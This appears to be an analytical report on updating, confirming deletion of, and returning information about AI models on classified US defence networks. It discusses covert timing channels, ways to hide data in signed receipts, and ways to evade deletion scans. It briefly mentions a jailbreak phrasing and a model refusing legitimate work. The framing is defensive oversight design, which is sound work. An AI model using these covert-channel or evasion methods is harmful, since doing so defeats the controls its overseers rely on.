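Once officials have approved a route, copying a large model to a classified network should take hours or, on slow equipment, a few days. In the few public cases, putting a model into use has taken much longer, apparently because it had to be tested, approved and connected to other software.

### How big the files are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the file sizes of their leading closed models. The best guide to those sizes is open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files total 1.56 TB, according to the blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The files average about 4.5 bits per parameter and are 2.6 times the size of the 600 GB example.

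Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site IT Home, estimates that the weights would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, carries an 8-bit label, which would suggest 2.8 TB. But software often packs two 4-bit numbers into one 8-bit byte, so the real size may be close to K3's.

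The Pentagon is unlikely to install a Chinese model, but closed American models of similar ability could well be as large.

### Transfer time

The time a transfer takes depends on the file's size and the usable rate, which is the speed at which the model's own data gets across:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ usable rate in bits per second

The 600 GB example is 4.8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit a second it takes 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes.

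The usable rate is often well below the speed of the cable. Sending every packet twice halves the usable rate, and the guard or its software may be slower than the link. OPSWAT, for example, sells a gigabit licence and a 100-megabit one. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* page lists top tested speeds of 6 gigabits a second for the company's standard guard and 800 megabits a second for a tactical version.

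| Usable rate | Example | 600 GB model | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | OPSWAT, 100-megabit licence | 13 h 20 min | 34 h 40 min |
| 500 Mbit/s | OPSWAT, gigabit licence | 2 h 40 min | 6 h 56 min |
| 800 Mbit/s | Boeing, tactical guard | 1 h 40 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 1 Gbit/s | Gigabit link at full speed | 80 min | 3 h 28 min |
| 6 Gbit/s | Boeing, standard guard | 13 min | 35 min |
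| 10 Gbit/s | 10-gigabit link at full speed | 8 min | 21 min |

Boeing doesn't say what data the testers used. A guard that only checks a safetensors header and computes a hash might come close to these speeds with a model, but one that runs several virus scanners over every piece would probably be slower.

Splitting the weights into pieces saves time when a release passes through several stages. Suppose 75 pieces of 8 GB each go through a scan on the low side, the crossing and a scan on the high side, and each stage takes two minutes per piece. If every stage waits for the whole model, the release takes 3 × 150 = 450 minutes. If each piece moves on as soon as it is ready, the last one finishes after 77 × 2 = 154 minutes.

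### A guard with a 400 MB limit

Some guards can't accept even one 8 GB piece. *Enabling the Transfer of Large Files Across Security Domains* (Hagemann, Klotz and Gießel, 2025) describes a system for sharing reconnaissance images, videos and reports within a military coalition. A two-way gateway made by INFODAS, Gießel's employer, connected two security domains. The gateway's hardware security module, a protected device for cryptographic work, limited each file to 400 MB, so large videos and satellite images couldn't get through.

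Any change to the gateway would have required a new approval from Germany's cybersecurity agency, so the researchers changed the software around it. Their version cuts a large file into chunks of at most 400 MB and sends them one after another. The receiver joins the chunks, computes a hash and compares it with the original file's hash, which the sender passes through the gateway separately. If the hashes differ, the receiver discards the file and logs the error. German authorities told the researchers that the idea seemed generally acceptable.

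The first tests failed because the gateway, as designed, deleted a header field that wasn't on its approved list. The software had used that field to mark each chunk's position in the file. The researchers could continue only by turning off this cleaning with developer tools, which nobody could do on a live system. They still need another way to tell the receiver where each chunk belongs.

With the cleaning off, a 660 MB file took between 3 minutes 38 seconds and 4 minutes 53 seconds. The fastest run used 25 MB chunks, but the researchers tried that size only once, and two runs with 100 MB chunks differed by 23 seconds.

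These times work out to between 18 and 24 megabits a second. The 600 GB example would need at least 1,500 chunks and take 2.3 to 3.1 days at those rates. The researchers tested transfers from the high side to the low side on a laboratory system, so these figures are only a rough guide to import times.

The test system also gave an error when the researchers sent two large files at once, and it handled interruptions badly. When they switched off either side during a transfer, the transfer didn't resume on its own after a restart, and if they had switched off the sender, the receiver showed no error message. An interruption near the end of a three-day transfer could waste most of that time, so a developer should still send the 75 pieces as separate files and let the software cut up each one.

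Splitting a file into chunks makes it harder to inspect. A filter that receives 400 MB from the middle of a safetensors file can't compare it with the header, and a virus scanner might miss a pattern that spans two chunks. These checks have to wait until the receiver has rebuilt the file.

Alternatively, the developer could divide the model between tensors so that each part is a complete, small safetensors file. This doesn't work if a single tensor exceeds the limit. According to Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3, the model has a vocabulary of about 160,000 word fragments and represents text as lists of 7,168 numbers. A table with one such list for each fragment would be about 2.3 GB at 16 bits per number, almost six times the German limit. The developer would have to split the table and change the serving software to reassemble it.

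### The whole timeline

The figures below assume that a developer releases a new version of a model already in use on a Secret network, and that the transfer route, cloud service and contract are in place. The transfer times come from the calculations above, and the other figures are rough estimates.

| Step | If all goes well | If it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80 minutes | 3 days |
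| Inspection and hash checks | 2 hours | 1 week |
| Loading | 10 minutes | 1 day |
| Behavioural testing | 1 week | 3 months |
| Authorisation | 1 day | 3 months |
| Switching users over | Minutes | 6 months |

The total is about eight days at best and a year at worst, though some steps can overlap. If these estimates are roughly right, the transfer takes less than 1% of that time in both cases.

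Inspection takes longer if the new model needs new software. According to 问舟, Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and replacing some of its attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other. Software written for K3 would need new code to run those layers. Moonshot AI also tells users of one popular library to turn on a setting that lets the library run code supplied with the model. A 1.5 TB update can therefore include programs as well as weights, and someone has to review those programs.

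Loading is quick by comparison. If the servers can read 2 GB a second from disk, the example model takes five minutes.

How long testing takes depends mostly on how much of it people do. A computer can put 10,000 prompts to a model in an afternoon. If people spend two minutes judging each answer, the judging takes 333 hours, or about four working days for a team of ten. Testing should take longer if the team finds a fault and the developer has to send a corrected version.

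Testers can do much of this testing before the crossing. If they test the model on an unclassified government cloud and its hash is the same on the Secret side, they then need to run only the tests that depend on the Secret system or use classified material.

Switching users to a new model may take minutes or months, depending on what they have built around the old one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, as saying that swapping models and installing new ones is simple. But staff have to disconnect each program that uses the old model separately, and users have to learn which mistakes the new one tends to make. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

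A new version of the same model should disrupt users less than switching to a competitor's model. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had to bring in other companies' models after Claude's removal, and that this work was about 90% complete in September 2026.

### What the public cases show

No public account appears to give both a model version's release date and the date people first used it on a classified network, so the available cases are only indirect evidence of how long an update takes.

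In late 2024, Claude became available on a Palantir platform approved for Secret data. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, it was the first large language model inside classified systems. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that, according to a person familiar with the product, the models could operate in Top Secret environments. The gap of about half a year doesn't show how long it took to move Claude Gov onto classified networks, because these were different models.

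The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes part of Anthropic's head start to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies, which made it possible to handle classified material in Amazon's cloud. A developer without access to an approved cloud and guard would need much more time. Boeing says its guard takes an average of 180 days to deploy.

The best-documented timeline is for an unclassified system. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for about three million staff. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported that it would debut in early July (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). The Pentagon launched it at Impact Level 5 on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

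The military's version of ChatGPT launched 203 days after it was announced and about eight weeks after the expected date. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, says the launch followed months of security testing. Sending 600 GB at 100 megabits a second would have taken about 0.3% of the 203 days. OpenAI was also adapting its product for the military, so an update to the same service should be much faster. But the project took over six months even though it did not have to cross into a classified network.

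### The 30-day target

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants new models in use much sooner. In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, he ordered the department's chief AI office to work out a delivery schedule with vendors that would allow the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release". The department is to make this a main criterion when choosing which models to buy.

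The strategy calls for rapid updates throughout the forces and includes a plan to put leading models on GenAI.mil at every classification level. It doesn't say whether the 30 days apply separately to each network. If they do, a model would have to reach Top Secret users by the same deadline as unclassified users. It is also unclear when the 30 days begin for a model such as Claude Gov, which the developer built for government customers and never released to the public.

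Thirty days is short compared with the ChatGPT project but not compared with the time between model releases. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro 101 days later, on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in June, and by early November 问舟 was comparing K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.1. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week".

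If a supplier releases a new version every 100 days and each one takes 30 days to reach users, the users have the newest version 70% of the time. If each version took 203 days, as ChatGPT did, users would always be at least two versions behind.

Updates also arrive more often when there are more suppliers. GenAI.mil now offers models from three companies. If each releases a version every 100 days, the department receives one about every 33 days. A testing team that needs 40 days per model and handles one at a time would fall further behind with each release. The department would have to add testers, let them work on several models at once or skip some versions.

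Hegseth's strategy targets the approval steps in particular. It directs the AI office to press for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts an authorisation another part has already given. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board should help with recurring obstacles, but a problem that appears just after one meeting could use up most of the 30 days before the board meets again.

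The strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry some risk, since an older model may have faults that its successor fixes. But testing is one of the longest steps, so officials under pressure to meet the deadline will be tempted to shorten it.

It isn't publicly known how often the department has met the target on classified networks. Michael said in September that users of Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude, but Vincent gives no version numbers or installation dates.

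### Smaller updates

A developer can often avoid sending the whole model. The table shows how long different kinds of update would take at 100 megabits a second.

| Update | Assumed size | Transfer time | Needs a particular version on the high side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 600 GB | 13 h 20 min | No |
| Difference file, with a tenth of the weights changed | 120 GB | 2 h 40 min | Yes |
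| Adapter | 8 GB | 11 min | Yes |
| Safety classifier | 4 GB | 5 min | Usually not |
| System prompt | 10 KB | Under 1 millisecond | No, but its effect may vary |

A difference file lists only the weights that changed. Suppose the old version contains the numbers 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the new one 7, 3, −2 and 0. The developer can send the instruction "change the third number to −2". The high side applies it to the old file and checks that the result has the same hash as the developer's new version.

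The saving depends on how many weights have changed, because the file must identify each changed weight and give its new value. If a tenth of the example's trillion weights have changed, scattered at random, identifying them takes about 59 GB even with the best possible coding, and their new values take another 60 GB. If nine-tenths have changed, the total is 59 + 540 = 599 GB, about the same as sending the whole model.

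Real difference files may be smaller, since further training often changes a weight only slightly and rounding removes many small changes. But this method doesn't suit every change. To get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, for example, the developer would have to send the replacement layers in full.

A difference file works only with the exact version it was made for. Applying it to a different version on the high side produces a model that nobody has trained or tested. The hash check will detect the mismatch and operators can reject the result, but they still won't have the update. A developer on the low side who can't see which version is installed may not learn that the update failed.

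The risk of missing a file grows with every update. Suppose a developer sends a monthly difference file that builds on the previous one, and 5% of these files never get installed. The chance that all 12 go in over a year is 0.95¹², or 54%. After the first failure, none of the later files will work until someone supplies the missing one.

A developer who can't find out which version is installed can more safely send the full model every time, which takes 13 hours at 100 megabits a second, or send cumulative changes, with each file containing everything that has changed since one fixed version. With cumulative changes, a site that missed March's update can go straight to April's, although the files will tend to grow as the model diverges from the fixed version.

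Cumulative updates require the site to keep the original version to apply them to, and that may be the model the developer wants removed. Sending a full copy every few releases would let the site delete the original, since later updates could be applied to the new copy.

Adapters are less of a problem because the base model's weights may stay the same through many adapter updates. A safety classifier that reads only the text of requests and answers can usually work with any version of the main model.

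None of these methods saves much testing. An adapter can change a model's answers on almost any subject, and even a new sentence in the system prompt may cause the model to refuse legitimate work, so a cautious tester would repeat most of the tests after either change. Smaller updates are most useful where the link is slow or staff carry the files on discs.

### What an urgent safety fix would face

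A developer can act within hours on a service it runs itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

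Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company's staff can't log in to Pentagon systems to modify or disable Claude during an operation. Any update needs approval from the government and its cloud provider, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic also told the federal appeals court that it has no visibility into the technology once it is deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It would therefore have trouble telling whether a fault was already causing harm.

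If a phrasing gets the model to ignore its restrictions, a new system prompt could be ready in a day and cross instantly. If officials are available and willing to approve it, it might be in use within two or three days. Retraining the model would take longer, and the new weights would then need at least the eight days estimated above. Both estimates assume the route is already approved for that type of file. If it isn't, the Pentagon's 24-to-48-hour temporary approval might help with the crossing, but officials would still have to decide whether to run the new version.

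The military might also refuse a fix. Hegseth's strategy requires the department to use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military work. A developer might stop a model from helping with cyberattacks to make it safer, but a military hacking unit might see that change as an unwanted restriction. The strategy sets no deadline for fixing a model already in use or for withdrawing an old version.

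The quickest protection against a fault in a model may be a written warning from the developer, which is much easier to get through a guard than an updated model. Operators on the high side can then turn off the affected feature or, if they still have an earlier version without the fault, go back to it within minutes. The mission owner has to decide whether losing the model for a few days would be worse than running it with a known fault.

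## What information can come back from the high side

A developer who sends a fix or a warning to a classified network gets no reply through the same link. Security designers leave out the return path because even an empty reply can leak secrets. But the network usually has other ways to send information out, and one of them could carry a short notice that an old model version is gone.

### The rule against writing down

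The ban on replies follows from a security model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US military in the 1970s. In the Bell-LaPadula model, a program may read information at its own classification level or below, but may write only at its own level or above. A program running at Secret can read an unclassified weather report and add to a Top Secret file, but it can't write to an unclassified file. This last restriction, known as "no write down", guards against malicious programs, such as a weather summariser that tries to copy secrets into an unclassified file.

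The rule applies regardless of what a program writes, so a "file received" message breaks it just as a war plan would. The model allows exceptions for trusted programs if someone can show that they will release only what they should. Guards that send data downward rely on this kind of exception.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes two ways to move data upward without breaking the rule. One is blind writing, in which the low side sends a message without learning whether it arrives, as with a diode. In the other, the high side fetches messages from a store on the low side. The low side still can't tell whether a message has been collected, so it has to delete messages without confirmation. If the high side checks the store once an hour and the store holds one message, the low side can safely send only one an hour. If the high side crashes,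 the low side may go on replacing messages that the high side hasn't read.

### How an empty acknowledgement leaks

Even a single fixed reply, confirming only that the last message arrived, can leak information because the high side can choose when to send it (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997, *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*).

Suppose an attacker has a program on each side of the boundary. The high-side program sends an acknowledgement promptly to signal a 0 and a little later to signal a 1, and the low-side program times the acknowledgements. A guard that inspects their contents would find nothing unusual.

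Under Kang and Moskowitz's worst-case formula, an ordinary protocol can leak at most one bit in the time the fastest acknowledgement takes. If the fastest acknowledgement takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 100 bits a second, or about a megabyte a day. That is very small compared with a 600 GB model, but enough for hundreds of pages of plain text.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's pump

The solution from Kang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, was a device they called the pump, which sits between the two networks. When the low side sends a message, the pump stores it in a buffer, acknowledges it and passes it on to the high side later. The high side's own acknowledgement goes no further than the pump.

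The buffer hides the high side's timing only while it has room. If a malicious program on the high side stops collecting messages, the buffer fills up. The pump then can't accept another message until the high side takes one, so the high side controls the timing again.

To prevent this, the pump delays its acknowledgements by random amounts. It keeps a running average of how long the high side has recently taken to respond, and adjusts the delays so that the low side waits about as long on average. A slow receiver therefore slows down the sender, which isn't possible with a diode, and the buffer rarely stays full. The random delays have no fixed maximum tied to their average. If they could never exceed 50 milliseconds, for example, any longer wait would have to come from the high side and could be used as a signal. When nobody is attacking, the delays barely slow the transfer, because the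 sender would have waited for the receiver anyway.

An acknowledgement from the pump means that the pump has received the message and is now responsible for delivering it. In the 1997 version, the buffer keeps its contents when the power fails, and after a restart the pump delivers any waiting messages on connections set up for recovery. But if a connection stays broken for more than a set number of hours, an administrator can clear the buffer after one last delivery attempt.

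A developer could use a pump to check whether all 75 pieces of a model had reached the boundary and resend any that hadn't, but wouldn't know whether anyone had installed the model. The message format is also poorly suited to such large files, because its two-byte length field limits each message to 65,535 bytes of data. The 600 GB example would take about 9.2 million messages, and every acknowledgement gives an attacker another chance to signal.

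### What still leaked, and what became of the pump

Kang and Moskowitz calculated that the pump's leak would be less than 1/*n* of an ordinary protocol's, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold. In the example above, a buffer for 100 messages would reduce the limit from 100 bits a second to one. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key could still leak in a little over four minutes. With a buffer for 10,000 messages, leaking the key would take about seven hours.

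The bound is also not fully proven. An attacker can try to signal by shifting the running average, and Kang and Moskowitz gave only an informal argument for that case because the full analysis was too complicated. They later found that a standard queueing formula underestimated how big the buffer needs to be.

The pump can also give away information in other ways. A malicious program on the low side might request connections to high-side programs to find out which ones exist, so an administrator has to register every permitted pair of programs in advance. If the high side fails, the pump closes the low side's connection, which reveals that something has gone wrong. Kang and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they had studied the pump's weaknesses in normal operation but not yet during connection set-up, error handling or recovery.

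The pump's first planned use was to copy an unclassified database to a more highly classified network. Six years later, it was still uncertified. In their thesis, *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes* (2003), navy lieutenants Holmgren and Rich drafted some of the documents needed for certification. They hoped the pump would replace the discs that staff were carrying to Top Secret machines.

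The thesis and the Naval Research Laboratory's *History and Heritage* page both make a stronger claim about the pump than the 1993 paper does. The thesis describes it as preventing a covert channel, and the page lists it as a cross-domain product that works "without leakage of information from the high network". The page gives no users or installation dates, so it is hard to say how widely the pump was adopted.

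### Other ways out of a classified network

A diode makes a reply impossible only on the link where it is installed. Staff elsewhere on the network may still send reports to allies every day through a guard or on discs. So if a developer hears nothing back, the link may physically prevent a reply, or the customer may not have arranged one.

The table compares the main routes for a US defence network. The times are rough estimates for a short message, except the equipment set-up times, which reflect the testing and approval described earlier.

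| Route | Who has to agree | What it can carry | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second diode, pointing outward, with filters | The information's owner, the department's cross-domain risk officials and the site's authorizing official | A steady stream of simple data, such as logs | Seconds once it is running; months to set up |
| Two-way guard | The same officials | Any data type with an approved downward filter | Seconds to minutes once it is running; months for a new filter |
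| Review and release of a document | A designated reviewer, under procedures the authorizing official has approved | Text and images that a person can read in full | Hours to weeks |
| Report by cleared staff | Nobody, if the fact is already unclassified; otherwise a security or classification officer | Facts a person can remember | Minutes to weeks |

### A second diode

Arnold (2016), in the US Army report *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, explains that adding a second diode in the opposite direction makes data enter at one point and leave at another, so operators can control each separately. Arnold acknowledges that the second diode may seem to defeat the purpose of the first, and says industry uses outward diodes to stream video and audio from secure networks to less secure ones.

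Industrial sites commonly use diodes that only let data out. Owl Cyber Defense (2019) advertises equipment that sends system logs, alarms and sensor readings from isolated control networks to outside users. SERDP-ESTCP, a Defense Department research programme, studied diodes for monitoring equipment in buildings and estimated that a continuous stream of data could cost less than one business trip.

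These examples are less relevant to a Secret network than they look. The operator of a power plant mainly wants to keep attackers out and doesn't much mind if an outsider learns the temperature of a pump, so an outward diode suits the plant well. On a classified network, outward is the dangerous direction, and the diode would carry a stolen document as readily as a log. A filter in front of the diode has to provide the protection. Logs are hard to filter because they often contain free text, such as file names and users' search terms. An AI system's logs might include parts of the prompts.

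### A two-way guard

Two-way guards already send far more complicated data from the high side than a deletion notice. According to Arnold, the Air Force's ISSE guard connects one high-side network to as many as eight low-side ones and handles emails, Office files, images and text chat. The guard in the CENTAUR system could process a zip file about every five minutes. The Air Force Research Laboratory has given Owl Cyber Defense a contract that covers live two-way video and audio between networks at different security levels and is due to run until July 2030.

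An agency with a two-way guard may still be permitted to use it in only one direction. Arnold reports that the Navy's Radiant Mercury guard could send properly marked data either way, but the Army's intelligence command appeared to have certified it only for imports. Arnold thought an export certification would be difficult but possible.

### Human review and cleared staff

Single documents usually come back through human review. Arnold says a designated security officer must review data before it can move from a classified network to an unclassified one, which takes even longer than a manual import. Anecdotally, these officers tend to hold back anything they are unsure about. Their caution makes sense, since an officer who releases a secret is likely to be in far more trouble than one who delays a harmless message.

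A developer can make the reviewing officer's job easier by asking for very little information back. The standard procedures for contractors already allow plain-text exports. An officer can read a two-line notice in full and review it with more confidence than a 50-page log.

Cleared staff can bring back information without carrying a file. An engineer who sees an administrator delete a model on the high side will still know about it after returning to an unclassified office, but may repeat it only if it is unclassified. The developer and the government need to settle in advance whether it is, because otherwise a careful engineer will say nothing.

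Senior officials can be more open, as Emil Michael was when he told reporters about the models Maven's users preferred. But they choose what to disclose and when, so a developer can't rely on such remarks to track a particular version.

### Designing a deletion receipt

A deletion receipt would be a short signed statement from the high side that a named model version has been deleted. No public document appears to describe one in use for AI models. The nearest precedent may be the pump's acknowledgement, a seven-byte message with a fixed layout and no room for free text.

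A receipt needs a little more. It could be a single line of plain text with four parts.

| Part | Length | What the guard accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the deleted model's manifest | 64 characters (256 bits) | One of 20 hashes on a list of versions the developer has issued |
| Date | 8 characters | Today or one of the previous six days |
| Site code | 4 characters | The code assigned to this site |
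| Digital signature | 128 characters (512 bits) | A signature that matches the site's public key |

The total is 204 characters, and a guard can check every one of them, as it can with a military position report. The hash identifies the exact version, which a name such as "version 5" might not. It also reveals nothing new about the model, because the developer computed the same hash before sending the files. Similarly, after a broken connection, the pump could send the low side a copy of the last message it had received from there, so that both sides knew where to resume.

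Whether a receipt proves that every copy is gone is a separate problem. The first hurdle is to persuade officials to let it out.

### Could an attacker hide secrets in it?

An attacker who controlled the high-side computers could try to hide data in the receipt. If the guard checked only that the hash had 64 valid characters, the attacker could send out a whole 256-bit encryption key in its place. The list of permitted hashes prevents this. With 20 hashes, seven dates and one site code, there are 140 valid combinations, so the attacker could send about seven bits per receipt.

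The signature is harder to restrict. With many signature schemes, the same message can have a huge number of valid signatures, and a compromised signing program could convey information by choosing among them. The guard can prevent this by checking the site's signature, removing it and signing the receipt with its own key. The developer then has to trust the guard's key, which must be kept out of reach of the other computers on the high side.

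As with acknowledgements, a site that can choose when to send receipts can use the timing to carry a message. The guard could instead send one notice at noon every Monday, reading "deleted" if it has received a valid receipt and "not confirmed" otherwise. The guard could also fill in the date itself.

For one model version, the high side would then control one yes-or-no answer a week, or 52 bits a year. At that rate, an attacker would need almost five years to leak a 256-bit key. The guard could reduce this further by blocking any change from "deleted" back to "not confirmed" unless a person approves it. Over a year, the first "deleted" could then appear in any of 52 weeks or not at all, which gives 53 possible histories, or less than six bits.

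These limits would make the receipt a very poor tool for stealing secrets. But the guard's software could still have a flaw, and any added downward flow gives an attacker a new target. An agency with no other downward link might reasonably decide that the receipt isn't worth the risk. The case against the receipt is weaker at a site whose guard already sends Office files and images to the low side, because an attacker there has much better options.

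### When the fact itself is secret

Filters can't help if the content of a legitimate receipt is classified. The fact that a certain model runs at a certain site may reveal what the site does. Receipts that are harmless individually may also reveal sensitive information when combined. Twelve sites that replace a model in the same week might be preparing for the same operation, and a site that never deletes an old version might have stopped maintaining its systems.

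One way to reveal less is to leave the site out of the notice sent to the developer. An office on the high side could collect receipts from all the sites and, once the last one arrives, release a single notice such as "all deployments of this version have ended". It could issue these notices only at the end of each quarter, so that the date reveals little. Batching makes the information less useful to the developer, because one slow site out of twelve would delay news of 11 prompt deletions. If the model has a serious fault, a delay of up to three months might make the notice nearly worthless as a safety measure.

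Another option is to give each site a random code and keep the list matching codes to sites on the high side. The developer could then count the sites that had confirmed without knowing where they were. But the number of sites may also be sensitive, and someone who knew one site's schedule might work out its code.

If an agency's use of the model is itself secret, the agency may not be able to release anything. The developer could instead have a few cleared employees read the receipts on the high side. They could tell the agency about a missing deletion, even if they couldn't tell most of their colleagues.

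### Who would approve it

The most practical obstacle is that nobody is responsible for arranging a receipt. The developer would benefit most from one but can't approve it. The official who could approve it would be blamed for a leak and would gain little from reassuring the developer. The cloud provider that runs the guard may have no reason to add a filter unless a customer asks for one.

An automatic receipt would also need full approval as a new downward flow. The 204-character message has a format that is unusually easy to describe, and a guard that already handles fixed-format text might need only a new ruleset. A site with no suitable guard would face months of work and a large bill.

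Having a person review each receipt before releasing it would avoid most of this. Suppose a developer issues a new version every 100 days to 50 sites, and each site returns one receipt for each version it deletes. That comes to about 180 receipts a year, or 15 hours of work if a reviewer spends five minutes on each. A reviewer could also refuse a receipt during a sensitive operation, when a guard with fixed rules would still release it.

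A message that needs review by a person can sit in a queue for weeks if it isn't urgent. To limit the delay, a contract could name the office that must release the receipt and set a deadline, such as ten working days after the deletion. It could also require that office to send a plain refusal if it decides the information is classified, so the developer would know that someone had considered the request and that the receipt hadn't been lost.

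## Confirming that an old model version was removed

When a customer tells an AI developer "we've removed version 5," they may mean only that the model is out of service and no longer receives user requests. Or they may mean that staff have deleted its files everywhere on the network, including backups and fine-tuned copies. In the most demanding sense, "removed" means that nobody could recover the model.

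An operator may have good reason to keep a model for months after taking it out of service. Changing the configuration setting that determines which weights the serving software loads can take a model out of service in seconds, and changing it back can restore the model just as quickly. Many operators will want to keep that option for a while in case the new version has a fault. An agency may also need the old model to work out why it gave a bad answer, and a party to a US lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence.

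How much a developer should ask for depends on why the model is being removed. If version 5 has a dangerous fault, taking it out of service removes most of the danger. If the developer is worried about theft, stored copies matter too, because a spy can steal a file that is no longer in use. A developer that has fallen out with its customer may want the model to be unrecoverable.

Deleting every copy is hard. Suppose the high side has one copy of the 600 GB example in the storage where the transfer arrived, one in the main model store, one in a second data centre, one on each of eight servers, one in a test laboratory and three in backups. That is 15 copies, or 9 TB. If the site can't edit its backups and keeps each one for 90 days, the deletion takes 90 days to finish. Someone may also have made other versions by tuning the model or rounding its weights again, or carried a copy to a Top Secret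 network on discs.

The developer normally keeps the original release on the low side, and someone with access to the transfer route could send version 5 up again unless the high side checks each import against its list of acceptable versions.

### Statements, scans and witnesses

The simplest evidence is a statement from the customer. Only a sentence or two has to leave the classified network, and the statement can cover any of the three meanings if the writer is precise. The most likely problem is an honest mistake. The official who signs the statement usually relies on a list of systems that other people compiled, which may omit a test laboratory that borrowed the model a year ago. A careful statement would therefore say who checked and give separate dates for taking the model out of service, deleting the working copies and letting the last backup expire.

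An inventory scan gives the official better evidence. The developer's manifest lists the hashes of the model's 75 pieces, so a program on the high side can search the disks for matching files. Reading 10 petabytes at 2 GB a second each would take one reader 58 days and 100 readers about 14 hours. The program can save most of that time by checking file sizes first and hashing only files of the right size.

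A hash search misses any copy whose bytes have changed, including copies that were tuned, compressed or rounded to a different precision. To find a tuned copy, the program could compare a sample of a file's weights with those at the same positions in the original model. With 10,000 sampled weights, the correlation between unrelated models should usually be within about 0.02 of zero, while the correlation between the original and a lightly tuned copy should be close to 1. The comparison should also work on rounded weights if the program can read the file format.

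A disk scan for the old model won't work against someone who is trying to hide it. That person could encrypt the file, or reorder the model's internal rows and columns without changing its answers. The scan also can't read a disc in a safe or a drive that is switched off. A clean result therefore supports the claim that staff deleted the files, but only for the disks that were scanned and only on that day. The result can be one line, so very little has to leave the high side.

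Cleared staff can check things that a program wasn't designed to check. A developer's engineer on site could send the system a test prompt, look at the configuration and ask an administrator about the backups. The engineer might also recognise a tuned copy of the old model under an unfamiliar name. But the engineer sees only the systems the customer shows them, and may not be allowed to tell colleagues about those systems.

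Visiting every site may be impractical, and a small random sample can easily miss the remaining copies. If five of 50 sites still have a copy, an engineer who visits five sites at random has a 42% chance of reaching at least one of them, and must then notice the copy. Visiting 20 sites raises the chance of reaching one to 93%.

Deletion receipts, in the short signed format described earlier, would provide more regular confirmation than visits. They work best if the program that deletes the model also issues the receipt. But the signature shows only that the site's system approved the message. Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the model's weights stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space. The program also can't delete a copy it doesn't know about. A site could make the program keep a register of every authorised copy and issue a receipt only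 when the last entry is gone, but the register would miss any copies an administrator made by hand.

### Attestation, keys and erasure proofs

Hardware can replace some of the trust in administrators. In remote attestation, a security chip reports which software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each component and adds it to a running value held in the chip:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

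The components might be the firmware, the operating system, the serving software and the model's manifest, in that order. If anyone swaps one of them, the final value changes. The chip signs the final value together with a random number chosen by whoever is checking, so the machine can't reuse an old report. For the report to cover the model itself, the serving software must check the weights against the manifest before loading them.

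Attestation is good evidence that a particular server is running version 6. If every server that can run a large model sends a report, it is also good evidence that version 5 is out of service. It doesn't show that the old files are gone from the disks, and an unregistered server won't send a report. The random number can travel up through a diode, but the signed report has to come down. Because the report may identify the machine and its software versions, an office on the high side would probably check it there and release only a yes or no.

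Encryption deals with stored copies more directly. If the site keeps the weights encrypted, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups that nobody remembers. The 32-byte key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so it can't be guessed. Destroying it is the best available evidence that a model is unrecoverable, but the model can still be recovered if someone has kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted weights. The servers have to decrypt the weights to use them, so an unencrypted copy exists in memory at least while the model is running. A tuned version may also have its own key, which would need to be destroyed separately.

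The developer still has to learn that the customer destroyed the key, which takes a message from the high side.

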